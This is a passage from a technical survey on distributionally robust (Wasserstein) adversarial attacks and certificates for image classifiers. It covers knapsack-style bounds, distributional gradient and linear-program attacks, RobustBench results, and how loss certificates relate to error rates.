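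The dual bound equals the attack's error rate, so no adversary can do better. With γ = 2.5, the surrogates are 0.75, 0.5, 0 and 0, which average 0.3125, and adding γ times the budget gives 0.5625. At p = 2 and the same radius, the budget is an average squared distance of 0.01. This is enough to move the nearest point and three quarters of the next point's mass, for an error rate of 43.75%.

A pointwise test checks only whether a point is within the limit. If the three farther points were all at a distance of 0.8, the pointwise error would still be 25%, but the worst case at p = 1 would fall from 56.25% to 34.4%.

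For a neural network, the exact distances to the boundary are unknown, and a search usually overestimates them. Suppose it finds errors at distances 0.12, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2 from the four points. The same budget then yields an error rate of only 48.3%, which is still a valid lower limit but almost 8 points below the true worst case.

### The distributional gradient attack

In 2023, Bai and colleagues turned their gradient approximation of the worst-case loss into an attack. At p = 2, each step moves each image a distance proportional to the size of its loss gradient, so some images move much farther than others. At p = ∞, all images move equally far, and the method becomes the ordinary fast-gradient or projected-gradient attack.

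After each step, the attack must bring the perturbed distribution back inside the Wasserstein ball. Computing the exact distance would require finding the matching between original and perturbed images with the smallest total distance. Bai and colleagues instead pair each image with its own perturbed copy, which can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it. If the total exceeds the limit, they shrink all the perturbations by the same factor.

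The choice of loss was crucial. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image is misclassified, so the attack keeps using budget on that image. Another common choice, the DLR loss, measures the true label's lead over the highest-scoring other label, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Bai and colleagues set this loss to zero for misclassified images, so the attack gains nothing by perturbing them further.

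The table gives average accuracies for CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks trained to resist attacks. It covers two ways of measuring the distance between images.

| Attack | Largest pixel change, ε = 8/255 | Euclidean distance, ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (AutoAttack) | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| p = 2, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| p = 2, DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
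| p = 2, rectified DLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

The ball at p = 2 contains every pointwise attack of the same radius, so the worst-case accuracy in the ball cannot be higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack. The accuracy of 79.00% under the DLR loss is therefore due to a weak attack and isn't evidence that the network is robust. Using only that loss would overestimate the worst-case accuracy by at least 33 points.

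Even the rectified attack leaves much of the damage undone, as the knapsack rule shows when applied to Bai and colleagues' own pointwise results. Take a ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 84.59% on unperturbed images, and measure pixel changes in brightness levels, where a radius of 8/255 is 8 levels. Pointwise attacks lowered its accuracy to 79.25% at 2 levels, 72.74% at 4 and 55.54% at 8. At least 5.34% of the images therefore have an error within 2 levels, another 6.51% within 4 and another 17.20% within 8. Moving all of them costs at most

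0.0534 × 4 + 0.0651 × 16 + 0.1720 × 64 = 12.3

in average squared levels. A radius of 4 levels at p = 2 allows 16, so the worst-case accuracy at that radius is at most 55.54%. The gradient attack found 64.73%.

One likely reason is that the gradient attack uses some of its budget on images that never cross the boundary, while the knapsack adversary does not move those images. Shrinking all the moves by the same factor can also return some images to the correct side.

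### Fast estimates of attacked accuracy

Bai and colleagues also derived a formula for the share of correct answers that a network keeps under the worst attack. Let V(0) be the ordinary average loss, V(ε) the worst-case loss at radius ε, and W the average loss on images the network already misclassifies. For small radii, they state that

share of correct answers kept ≥ (W − V(ε))/(W − V(0))

Turning a correct answer into a wrong one raises the loss, so a limited rise in loss allows only a limited number of new errors. For example, suppose accuracy is 90%, the average loss is 0.2 on correct answers and 2.0 on wrong ones, and an attack can raise the overall loss from 0.38 to at most 0.50. The formula gives 1.50/1.62, or 92.6%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 83.3%.

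This treats each new error as if it had the loss of an average old one. But an efficient attack moves an image just across the boundary, where the loss is lower. If each new error had a loss of 0.7, a rise of 0.12 could flip 24% of the images and reduce accuracy to 66%. Bai and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no shift in the ball noticeably changes the distribution of the correctly classified images. Moving every image by ε in the same direction would generally violate this assumption.

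In practice they replace V(ε) with its gradient approximation, which makes the estimate fast. For a batch of 100 images and a large network, it took 1.46 seconds, compared with 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack. A single step of their attack gives a corresponding upper limit. For the ResNet-18 at p = 2 and a radius of 1 level, the two values translate to accuracies of 69.7% and 82.6%.

In the published version of the paper, Bai and colleagues call the lower number "asymptotically certified" and acknowledge that they cannot say up to what radius it holds. At 8 levels, the number exceeded the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks.

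The estimate can also fail at much smaller radii. For a network that RobustBench lists as Wang2020Improving, it puts accuracy above 82.0% at p = 2 and a radius of 1 brightness level. Pointwise attacks lowered this network's accuracy from 87.51% to 82.15% at 2 levels and 75.47% at 4. Flipping the 5.36% of images within 2 levels of an error uses at most 0.21 of the budget of 1, measured in mean squared distance. The remaining 0.79 is enough to flip another 4.9% of images, each at a squared distance of at most 16. The worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 77.2%, which is below the estimated 82.0%, so the estimate is not a certificate even at this radius.

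Bai and colleagues suggest improving the estimate by using the loss from a longer attack as V(ε). This narrows the gap to the worst-case loss, but an attack can only underestimate that loss, and a V(ε) that is too low makes the network look more robust than it is.

### Finding errors first, then dividing the budget

The October 2026 version of the paper by Le and colleagues separates two tasks that the gradient attack combines: finding nearby errors and deciding how much mass to send to each. The method works as follows:

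1. For each correctly classified image, select the wrong labels with the highest scores: three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and ten for ImageNet.
2. For each of these labels, take up to 16 steps, each a quarter of the radius long, in the direction that most raises its score relative to the true label's.
3. As soon as a step produces an error, locate the boundary by bisection. This means repeatedly testing the midpoint between a correctly classified input and a misclassified one, and keeping the half that contains the boundary. Eight rounds narrow the gap to about a thousandth of the radius.
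4. Keep the closest error found for each image.
5. Solve a linear program that divides each image's mass between its original position and the error, so as to maximize the total error rate within the budget.

The linear program has one constraint for each of the N images and one for the shared budget, so some best solution uses at most N + 1 points and splits at most one image, as in Gao and Kleywegt's theorem. With a single candidate error per image, the program gives the same answer as the knapsack rule.

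The resulting error rate is a valid lower bound even if the search in the earlier steps was poor. The program also accepts errors found by other attacks, and several candidates for the same image.

At p = ∞ there is no shared budget to divide, so the linear program adds little. In the cases Le and colleagues could compare, it changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points.

### Results on 18 networks

Le and colleagues tested ten CIFAR-10 networks, four CIFAR-100 networks and four ImageNet networks from RobustBench. They used all 10,000 test images from each CIFAR dataset and 5,000 ImageNet validation images. Distance is the largest change to any pixel value. The table gives the lowest accuracy found by any attack they compared for each of three ResNet-18 networks.

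| Dataset | Radius ε | No attack | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

The CIFAR-10 network is the ResNet-18 from the knapsack calculation above. When Le and colleagues ran the 2023 gradient attack on it at p = 2, accuracy was 46.71%. Using that attack to supply candidate errors for the linear program lowered accuracy to 31.42%, and their own search lowered it to 25.19%. The gradient attack alone therefore overstated the network's worst-case accuracy by more than 20 points. The drop to 31.42% is not all due to the linear program, because they also ran the gradient attack at four times the radius and refined its errors by bisection.

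Bisection matters because most attacks stop at any error within their limit rather than the nearest one. Adding it to four other attacks lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points at p = 1 and p = 2. This also explains why AutoAttack was the strongest source of candidates at p = ∞ but not at lower p. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at p = 2, AutoAttack's candidates lowered accuracy to 34.96% in 104 minutes, while Le and colleagues' search lowered it to 25.19% in 4 minutes.

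At p = 2, their search gave the lowest average accuracy on all three datasets, 4 to 7 points below the best of four other attacks. At p = 1, it gave the lowest average on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 its average was 2.80%, compared with 2.43% for the best other attack. The CIFAR-10 averages include one network with no defence, whose accuracy was zero under every attack at both values of p. Without that network, the average for their search at p = 2 would be 32.8% instead of 29.5%.

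These accuracies could still be too high, because the search can move each image by at most four times the radius, which is 32 brightness levels on CIFAR. An adversary at p = 1 may benefit from longer moves, although changes of that size are already easy to see.

### What leaderboards leave out

RobustBench ranks networks by accuracy under pointwise attacks. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this accuracy is 55.54%, more than twice what remains at p = 2 and more than four times what remains at p = 1. The leaderboard figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of accuracy under shifts that affect some inputs much more than others.

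The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. Among the six strongest CIFAR-10 networks that Le and colleagues tested, five stay in the same order at p = ∞, 2 and 1. The exception, published by Xu and colleagues in 2023, ranks last at p = ∞ (65.84%) but second at p = 2 (40.76%) and p = 1 (27.69%).

The larger set of networks in the 2023 study has wider discrepancies. Two large networks had similar pointwise accuracies at 8 levels, 66.58% and 66.11%, but kept 47.97% and 59.34% respectively under the gradient attack at p = 2. The network with the highest pointwise accuracy, 70.69%, kept only 55.17%. Some of these differences may reflect how well the gradient attack worked on each network, given how much accuracy the newer attack removed from other networks.

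Leaderboards would be more useful if they listed the distance from each test image to the nearest error found. Anyone could then use the knapsack rule to compute an upper limit on accuracy for any order and radius, without running another attack.

Bai and colleagues complained in 2023 that even papers motivated by distributional shifts tested their networks with pointwise attacks. Sinha and colleagues were partly an exception, since they also used a penalized adversary that could move some images farther than others. The practice continues in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), which trains networks against a smoothed version of the Wasserstein ball but tests them with a projected-gradient attack that limits the Euclidean change to each image. The method improved accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but this test cannot show how much the method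 helps against an adversary whose budget limits only the average change across images.

### The Partial Sinkhorn attack

The attack in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2026) addresses wasted budget differently. It limits the average change at p = 1 and keeps an ordinary classification loss. It treats each image as a quantity of brightness to be moved from pixel to pixel, and adds an entropy term that discourages extreme moves. The algorithm repeatedly replaces the loss with a linear approximation and solves the resulting transport problem by rescaling the rows of a matrix.

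On two-dimensional artificial data, the attack without the entropy term pushed misclassified points deeper into the wrong class. With the entropy term, points near the boundary moved just far enough to cross it. Bertolace and colleagues then attacked linear classifiers that separate two pairs of MNIST digits, 0 from 1 and 3 from 8. Their method lowered accuracy more than the fast-gradient method when the average change was small, and about as much when it was large.

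This is a modest test, because the fast-gradient method takes only one step and a linear classifier is easy to attack exactly. The analysis also assumes the loss is convex in the input, which generally excludes deep networks. Like the 2023 attack, the method moves all of an image's probability mass to a single point.

The propositions of Bertolace and colleagues do not establish their remark that the optimal value of their penalized problem is at least as high as the worst-case loss, which would make that value a certificate. As the weight of the entropy term shrinks to zero, the penalized value approaches the loss under the best attack that moves whole images, which can be lower than the true worst case.

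### Upper and lower bounds for the same network

As of December 2026, no published study appears to give both a proved upper bound and a lower bound from an attack on the worst case for the same large network, at the same radius and the same finite order. Bai and colleagues come closest, but one of their two numbers is only an estimate. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Le and colleagues plotted both bounds and found that they met, but for a network with two inputs and eight hidden units. Kumar and colleagues compared certified accuracy with accuracy under attack, but the certificate covered a randomized network and the attack targeted an undefended one.

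Part of the difficulty is that most certificates for ordinary networks bound the cross-entropy, while attack studies count errors. For large networks, those certificates are also usually too loose to be useful.

Without a certificate, the only upper bound on the error rate is 100%. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 8 levels and p = 2, the attack shows that the worst-case error is at least 74.81%, so even a perfect certificate could lower that bound by at most 25.19 points. For the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet ResNet-18s at p = 1, the attack raised the error to 100.00%, so no certificate could be useful at those radii.

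Certificates could help more at small radii. At 1 level and p = 2, the knapsack rule and the 2023 pointwise results show that the CIFAR-10 network's worst-case error is at least 25.7%, but nobody has proved that it is below 100%.

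## What a bound on loss says about accuracy

Most certificates for ordinary networks bound the average cross-entropy, but users want to know how often the classifier will be wrong. A bound on the loss also limits the error rate, because cross-entropy is never negative and every error adds at least a fixed positive amount to the total.

### From loss to error rate

When a classifier gets an example wrong, some wrong label has at least as high a probability as the true one. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the true label's probability is at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. Correct examples can only add to the average. For every distribution Q, therefore,

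error rate under Q ≤ E_Q[ℓ]/ln 2

If C is a certificate, the worst-case error rate over the ball is at most C/0.693, regardless of the number of classes. A certificate of 0.20 therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 28.9%, while one above 0.693 gives no useful bound on the error rate.

The conversion from loss to error rate is exact only when every error has a loss of ln 2 and every correct answer has a loss of zero. Confident errors make the resulting error rate much too high. If the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.1%, the loss is 6.9, so that one error is counted as about ten.

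Clipping the loss at ln 2 removes this excess. The clipped loss is still ln 2 for every error, so the earlier certificate for clipped losses gives

worst-case error ≤ [γρ + average of min(φ_γ, ln 2)]/ln 2

Suppose that 95% of the examples have a surrogate of 0.05, the other 5% have a surrogate of 20, and γρ is 0.04. The ordinary certificate is 1.09, which is too large to limit the error rate. The clipped version limits the error rate to 17.6%. With 10,000 fresh examples, allowing for sampling error adds only 1.5 percentage points to this limit at 99% confidence.

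### Why a lower loss can hide more errors

A valid bound on each classifier's error rate does not ensure that the classifier with the lower loss makes fewer errors. Le and colleagues determined which losses always rank classifiers correctly. Their theorem requires that, for every finite dataset, every positive radius and every pair of classifiers, the one with the higher worst-case error also has the higher worst-case loss. This happens only if

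ℓ = b_y + a × (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer)

where a is positive and the offset b_y depends only on the true label. Such a loss does rank classifiers correctly, because moves within the ball never change a label and the offsets therefore add the same constant to every classifier's worst-case loss. But it is just the error indicator in different units, so no smooth loss qualifies.

A classifier with lower cross-entropy can make more errors, because cross-entropy also depends on confidence. With two classes, suppose a confident classifier assigns the true label a probability of 99% on nine tenths of the examples and 40% on the rest. Its error rate is 10% and its average loss is 0.10. A more cautious classifier that assigns the true label 85% every time makes no errors, but its average loss is 0.16.

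This example involves no shift. To extend the argument to a positive radius, Le and colleagues place the data points far apart and keep each classifier's scores constant in a wide region around each point. An adversary can then move very little mass out of these regions. Images have a limited range of pixel values, which leaves less room to spread the points. For bounded inputs, the proof therefore uses a small radius instead.

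A second theorem shows how badly the ranking can fail. At any positive radius, a classifier with a worst-case error arbitrarily close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than one with no errors anywhere in the ball. The construction for finite p needs only one data point, with true label 1:

1. The cautious classifier gives label 1 a score of 0.01 and label 2 a score of 0 at every input. Because its scores are constant, moving the data point changes nothing. It is always right, with a loss of 0.688.
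2. The confident classifier is right with a loss of 0.01 everywhere except at one input, where the two scores tie. The tie counts as an error and has a loss of 0.693.
3. At p = 2, put that input at a distance of 1.005ε from the data point. The adversary's budget is then enough to move 99% of the mass there.

| Classifier | Worst-case loss | Worst-case error | Error bound from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
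| Cautious | 0.688 | 0% | 99.3% |
| Confident | 0.686 | 99% | 99.0% |

The same construction works for any loss whose values on correct answers and errors overlap or meet, provided some correct answers have a lower loss than every error. The logistic, hinge and DLR losses satisfy this condition, as does the plain margin loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the true label's score.

For cross-entropy, the range of losses shared by correct and incorrect predictions grows with the number of classes. With ten classes, a prediction can be correct with a probability of only 11% on the true label if the other nine have about 9.9% each, and the loss is then 2.21. An error with 49% on the true label and 51% on another has a loss of only 0.71. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would select the correct prediction over this error, so it can miss an error that it could have caused. *Adversarial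 Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) gives an example of this failure for attacks on single inputs.

The conversion from loss to error limits how misleading the ranking by loss can be. A classifier with a worst-case loss of 0.10 has a worst-case error of at most 14.4%, so a competitor with a higher loss can have a worst-case error at most 14.4 percentage points lower. A reversal as extreme as the one in the table requires losses close to 0.693 or above, where the conversion guarantees almost nothing about error.

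### Reversals among CIFAR-10 networks

Le and colleagues also looked for reversals among trained networks. They compared the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from the previous section with eight other networks, using the candidate points found by their distributional attack. For each network, they divided the probability mass among these points once to maximize the error rate and once to maximize the cross-entropy loss. One of the eight networks had higher accuracy than the ResNet-18 but higher loss, at p = 1, 2 and ∞.

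Both numbers are lower bounds, so the exact worst cases could rank differently. This matters more for the loss because the search looks for the nearest errors, which lie just across the decision boundary. Cross-entropy there is often far below the maximum that the allowed shift could produce.

In the illustration of the second theorem, the reference distribution for each of the eight pairs of networks consisted of one unmodified test image. One network misclassified this image, while the other classified it and all its candidate points correctly. In every pair, the network with 100% error had the lower loss.

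The adversary could do no better with any available candidate than by leaving the image unchanged, so these reversals come from the networks' ordinary predictions, not from the distribution shift. The 0% error rate means only that none of the candidates was misclassified, and a longer search might find an error. Since Le and colleagues selected the images to show a reversal, the result proves that trained networks can disagree in this way but not that they often do.

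### Comparing and training networks

Neither theorem invalidates a certificate. If a proof shows that the worst-case loss is at most 0.20, the worst-case error is at most 28.9%, regardless of any other network's loss.

The theorems undermine the use of certificates to choose between networks. Even without the theorems, one network's certificate might be lower than another's only because it is a tighter bound. To prove that network A has a lower worst-case error than network B, a developer needs an upper bound on A's worst-case error below the error an attack has found for B at the same radius and order.

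The theorems imply that a training step that lowers the worst-case cross-entropy may raise the worst-case error. They do not show that such steps are common, because they allow any scoring function, including one with a single isolated error, and a training procedure may never produce such a function.

On a fixed distribution, if the classifier can be any function, driving the expected cross-entropy to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. Real model classes are more limited, and the guarantee can then fail. Le and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Ben-David and colleagues showing that, with two classes, the linear classifier that minimizes a convex loss can be wrong almost all the time even though another linear classifier is almost always right.

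### Certifying the error rate through distances

Replacing the loss with the error indicator in the dual problem does not work directly, because the indicator is flat except at the decision boundary, where it jumps from 0 to 1. Its gradient is zero at the data point, so gradient ascent on the inner problem stays where it starts. The Lipschitz certificate and the concavity condition also depend on a finite limit on slope or curvature, which the jump rules out. Kumar and colleagues avoid the jump by randomizing the input, which makes the probability of an error change gradually.

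Duality itself still holds, and the inner problem becomes simple to state. An adversary gains nothing by moving a correctly classified example unless the move produces an error, so it either leaves the example alone or moves it to the nearest error. If c(z) is the transport cost of that move, the surrogate is the larger of 0 and 1 − γc(z). Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, use this form of the dual:

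worst-case error = min over γ > 0 of {γρ + average of max(0, 1 − γc(z))}

For a finite sample, its solution is the knapsack rule from the previous section. Applying the rule requires the distance from each example to the nearest error, which is hard to find for a deep network.

However, a certificate does not need the exact distances. Underestimating them can only raise the computed error rate, so proven lower limits on the distances give a certificate, just as the distances found by an attack give a lower bound on the worst-case error rate. *Distributionally Robust Universal Classification* (Chen and Xie, 2025) proves for a closely related problem that smaller distances can only raise the computed error rate.

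In the previous section's example, four points lay at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 from the boundary, and the worst-case error at p = 1 and a radius of 0.1 was 56.25%. If a verifier proved that the distances were at least 0.08, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5, the same rule would give a certified upper bound of 64.2% on the error rate.

If the score vector has Lipschitz constant K, the true label's lead over any other label shrinks by at most √2·K per unit of distance the input moves. An example with a lead of m is therefore at least m/(√2·K) from an error. This often gives a much tighter error bound than applying K to the loss.

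The logistic example shows the difference. The score is 4x, so it is 3.6 at the data point x = 0.9, and it falls by at most 4 per unit of distance. The nearest error is therefore at least 0.9 away. The table gives error bounds at p = 2 and a radius of 0.1.

| Method | Bound on the loss | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz certificate for the loss | 0.427 | 61.6% |
| Dual certificate with γ = 3 | 0.058 | 8.4% |
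| Exact worst-case loss | 0.0413 | 6.0% |
| Distance to the boundary | none | 1.2% |

The last figure is also the true worst-case error. Even a perfect certificate for the loss gives an error bound almost five times as high, because the certified loss includes the loss on correct answers.

The distance method can keep its advantage even when the Lipschitz constant is large. For the earlier network with four layers of norm 3, √2·K is about 115. If every example had a lead of 10, each would be at least 0.087 from the nearest misclassified input. At p = 2 and a radius of 0.01, the worst-case error would then be at most 1.3%, while the Lipschitz certificate for the loss would exceed 1.1, which is too large to guarantee any accuracy. At a radius of 0.1, the distance method would give no guarantee either.

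### Training against the error rate

For p = 1, Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the worst-case error is at most r exactly when the fraction r of examples closest to an error is, on average, at least ε/r away from one. Keeping the worst-case error at or below 10% therefore requires the closest tenth of the examples to be at least 10ε from an error on average.

For a finite sample and a sufficiently small radius, the best classifier is the one with the widest margin among those that make the fewest errors. Training against pointwise attacks of size ε does not select for the widest margin, since any margin wider than ε is enough to resist those attacks.

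For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance is the score y(w·x + b) divided by the norm of w, where y is 1 or −1. Choosing the scale of w so that its norm equals γ turns the dual into an ordinary training objective:

ε‖w‖ + average ramp loss

The ramp loss is 1 for scores of zero or below, falls linearly to 0 at a score of 1, and stays at 0 for higher scores. Its upper limit keeps badly misclassified examples from dominating the average, but it also makes the objective nonconvex. A mixed-integer program can find the exact minimum for small problems. For larger problems, Ho-Nguyen and Wright minimize a smoothed version with gradient methods.

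They tested this on artificial data from three distributions. With enough examples, all 20 random starting points led to the same solution in every trial. This took 800 to 1,600 examples in 5 dimensions and 6,400 to 12,800 in 40. They also flipped the labels of about 5%, 10% or 15% of the training points and moved those points farther from the boundary. This sharply raised the test error of a classifier trained with the hinge loss, while the ramp-loss classifier's error was much more stable.

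The experiment supports using the ramp loss to protect against bad labels, but the Wasserstein ball excludes changed labels. The experiment also covers only linear classifiers. Deep networks have no comparable formula for the distance, so the ramp objective can't be applied to them directly.

Le and colleagues also describe work from 2022 by Yang and Gao, which relates the effect of this kind of training to the radius and the density of examples near the boundary. A short calculation shows why density matters. Let g be the share of correctly classified examples per unit of distance close to the boundary. At p = 1, moving all examples within a distance t to the boundary costs gt²/2 and adds gt to the error rate. Setting the cost equal to ε gives

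added error ≈ √(2gε)

With g = 0.5, a radius of 0.01 adds 10 percentage points to the error rate, and a quarter of that radius still adds 5. For a smooth loss at p = 2, a quarter of the radius adds only about a quarter as much. To keep the worst-case error low, training must therefore move the boundary to where there are few examples. Because the error rises so steeply at small radii, a radius of order 1/n adds error of order 1/√n, the usual size of the sampling error.

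Chen and Xie optimize the worst-case error without requiring the classifier to be linear or have any other particular form. They let the adversary change a label, which counts as moving the example a fixed distance κ. An example's effective distance to an error is therefore the smaller of κ and its distance without a label change. In the four-point example, κ = 0.3 would raise the worst-case error from 56.25% to 58.3%. A radius of κ or more always allows an error rate of 100%.

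Searching over all possible classifiers is intractable, so the method restricts the adversary to inputs that appear in the sample. The resulting mixed-integer program grows in proportion to the number of examples and labels, and a faster algorithm finds a solution at most twice as bad as the best. The method gives each new input the label assigned to the nearest training input. In the paper's experiments, it did better on new data than logistic regression and neural networks. But the restricted adversary is weaker than the full one, so for a finite sample the program's optimal value can be below the true worst-case error and is not a certificate.
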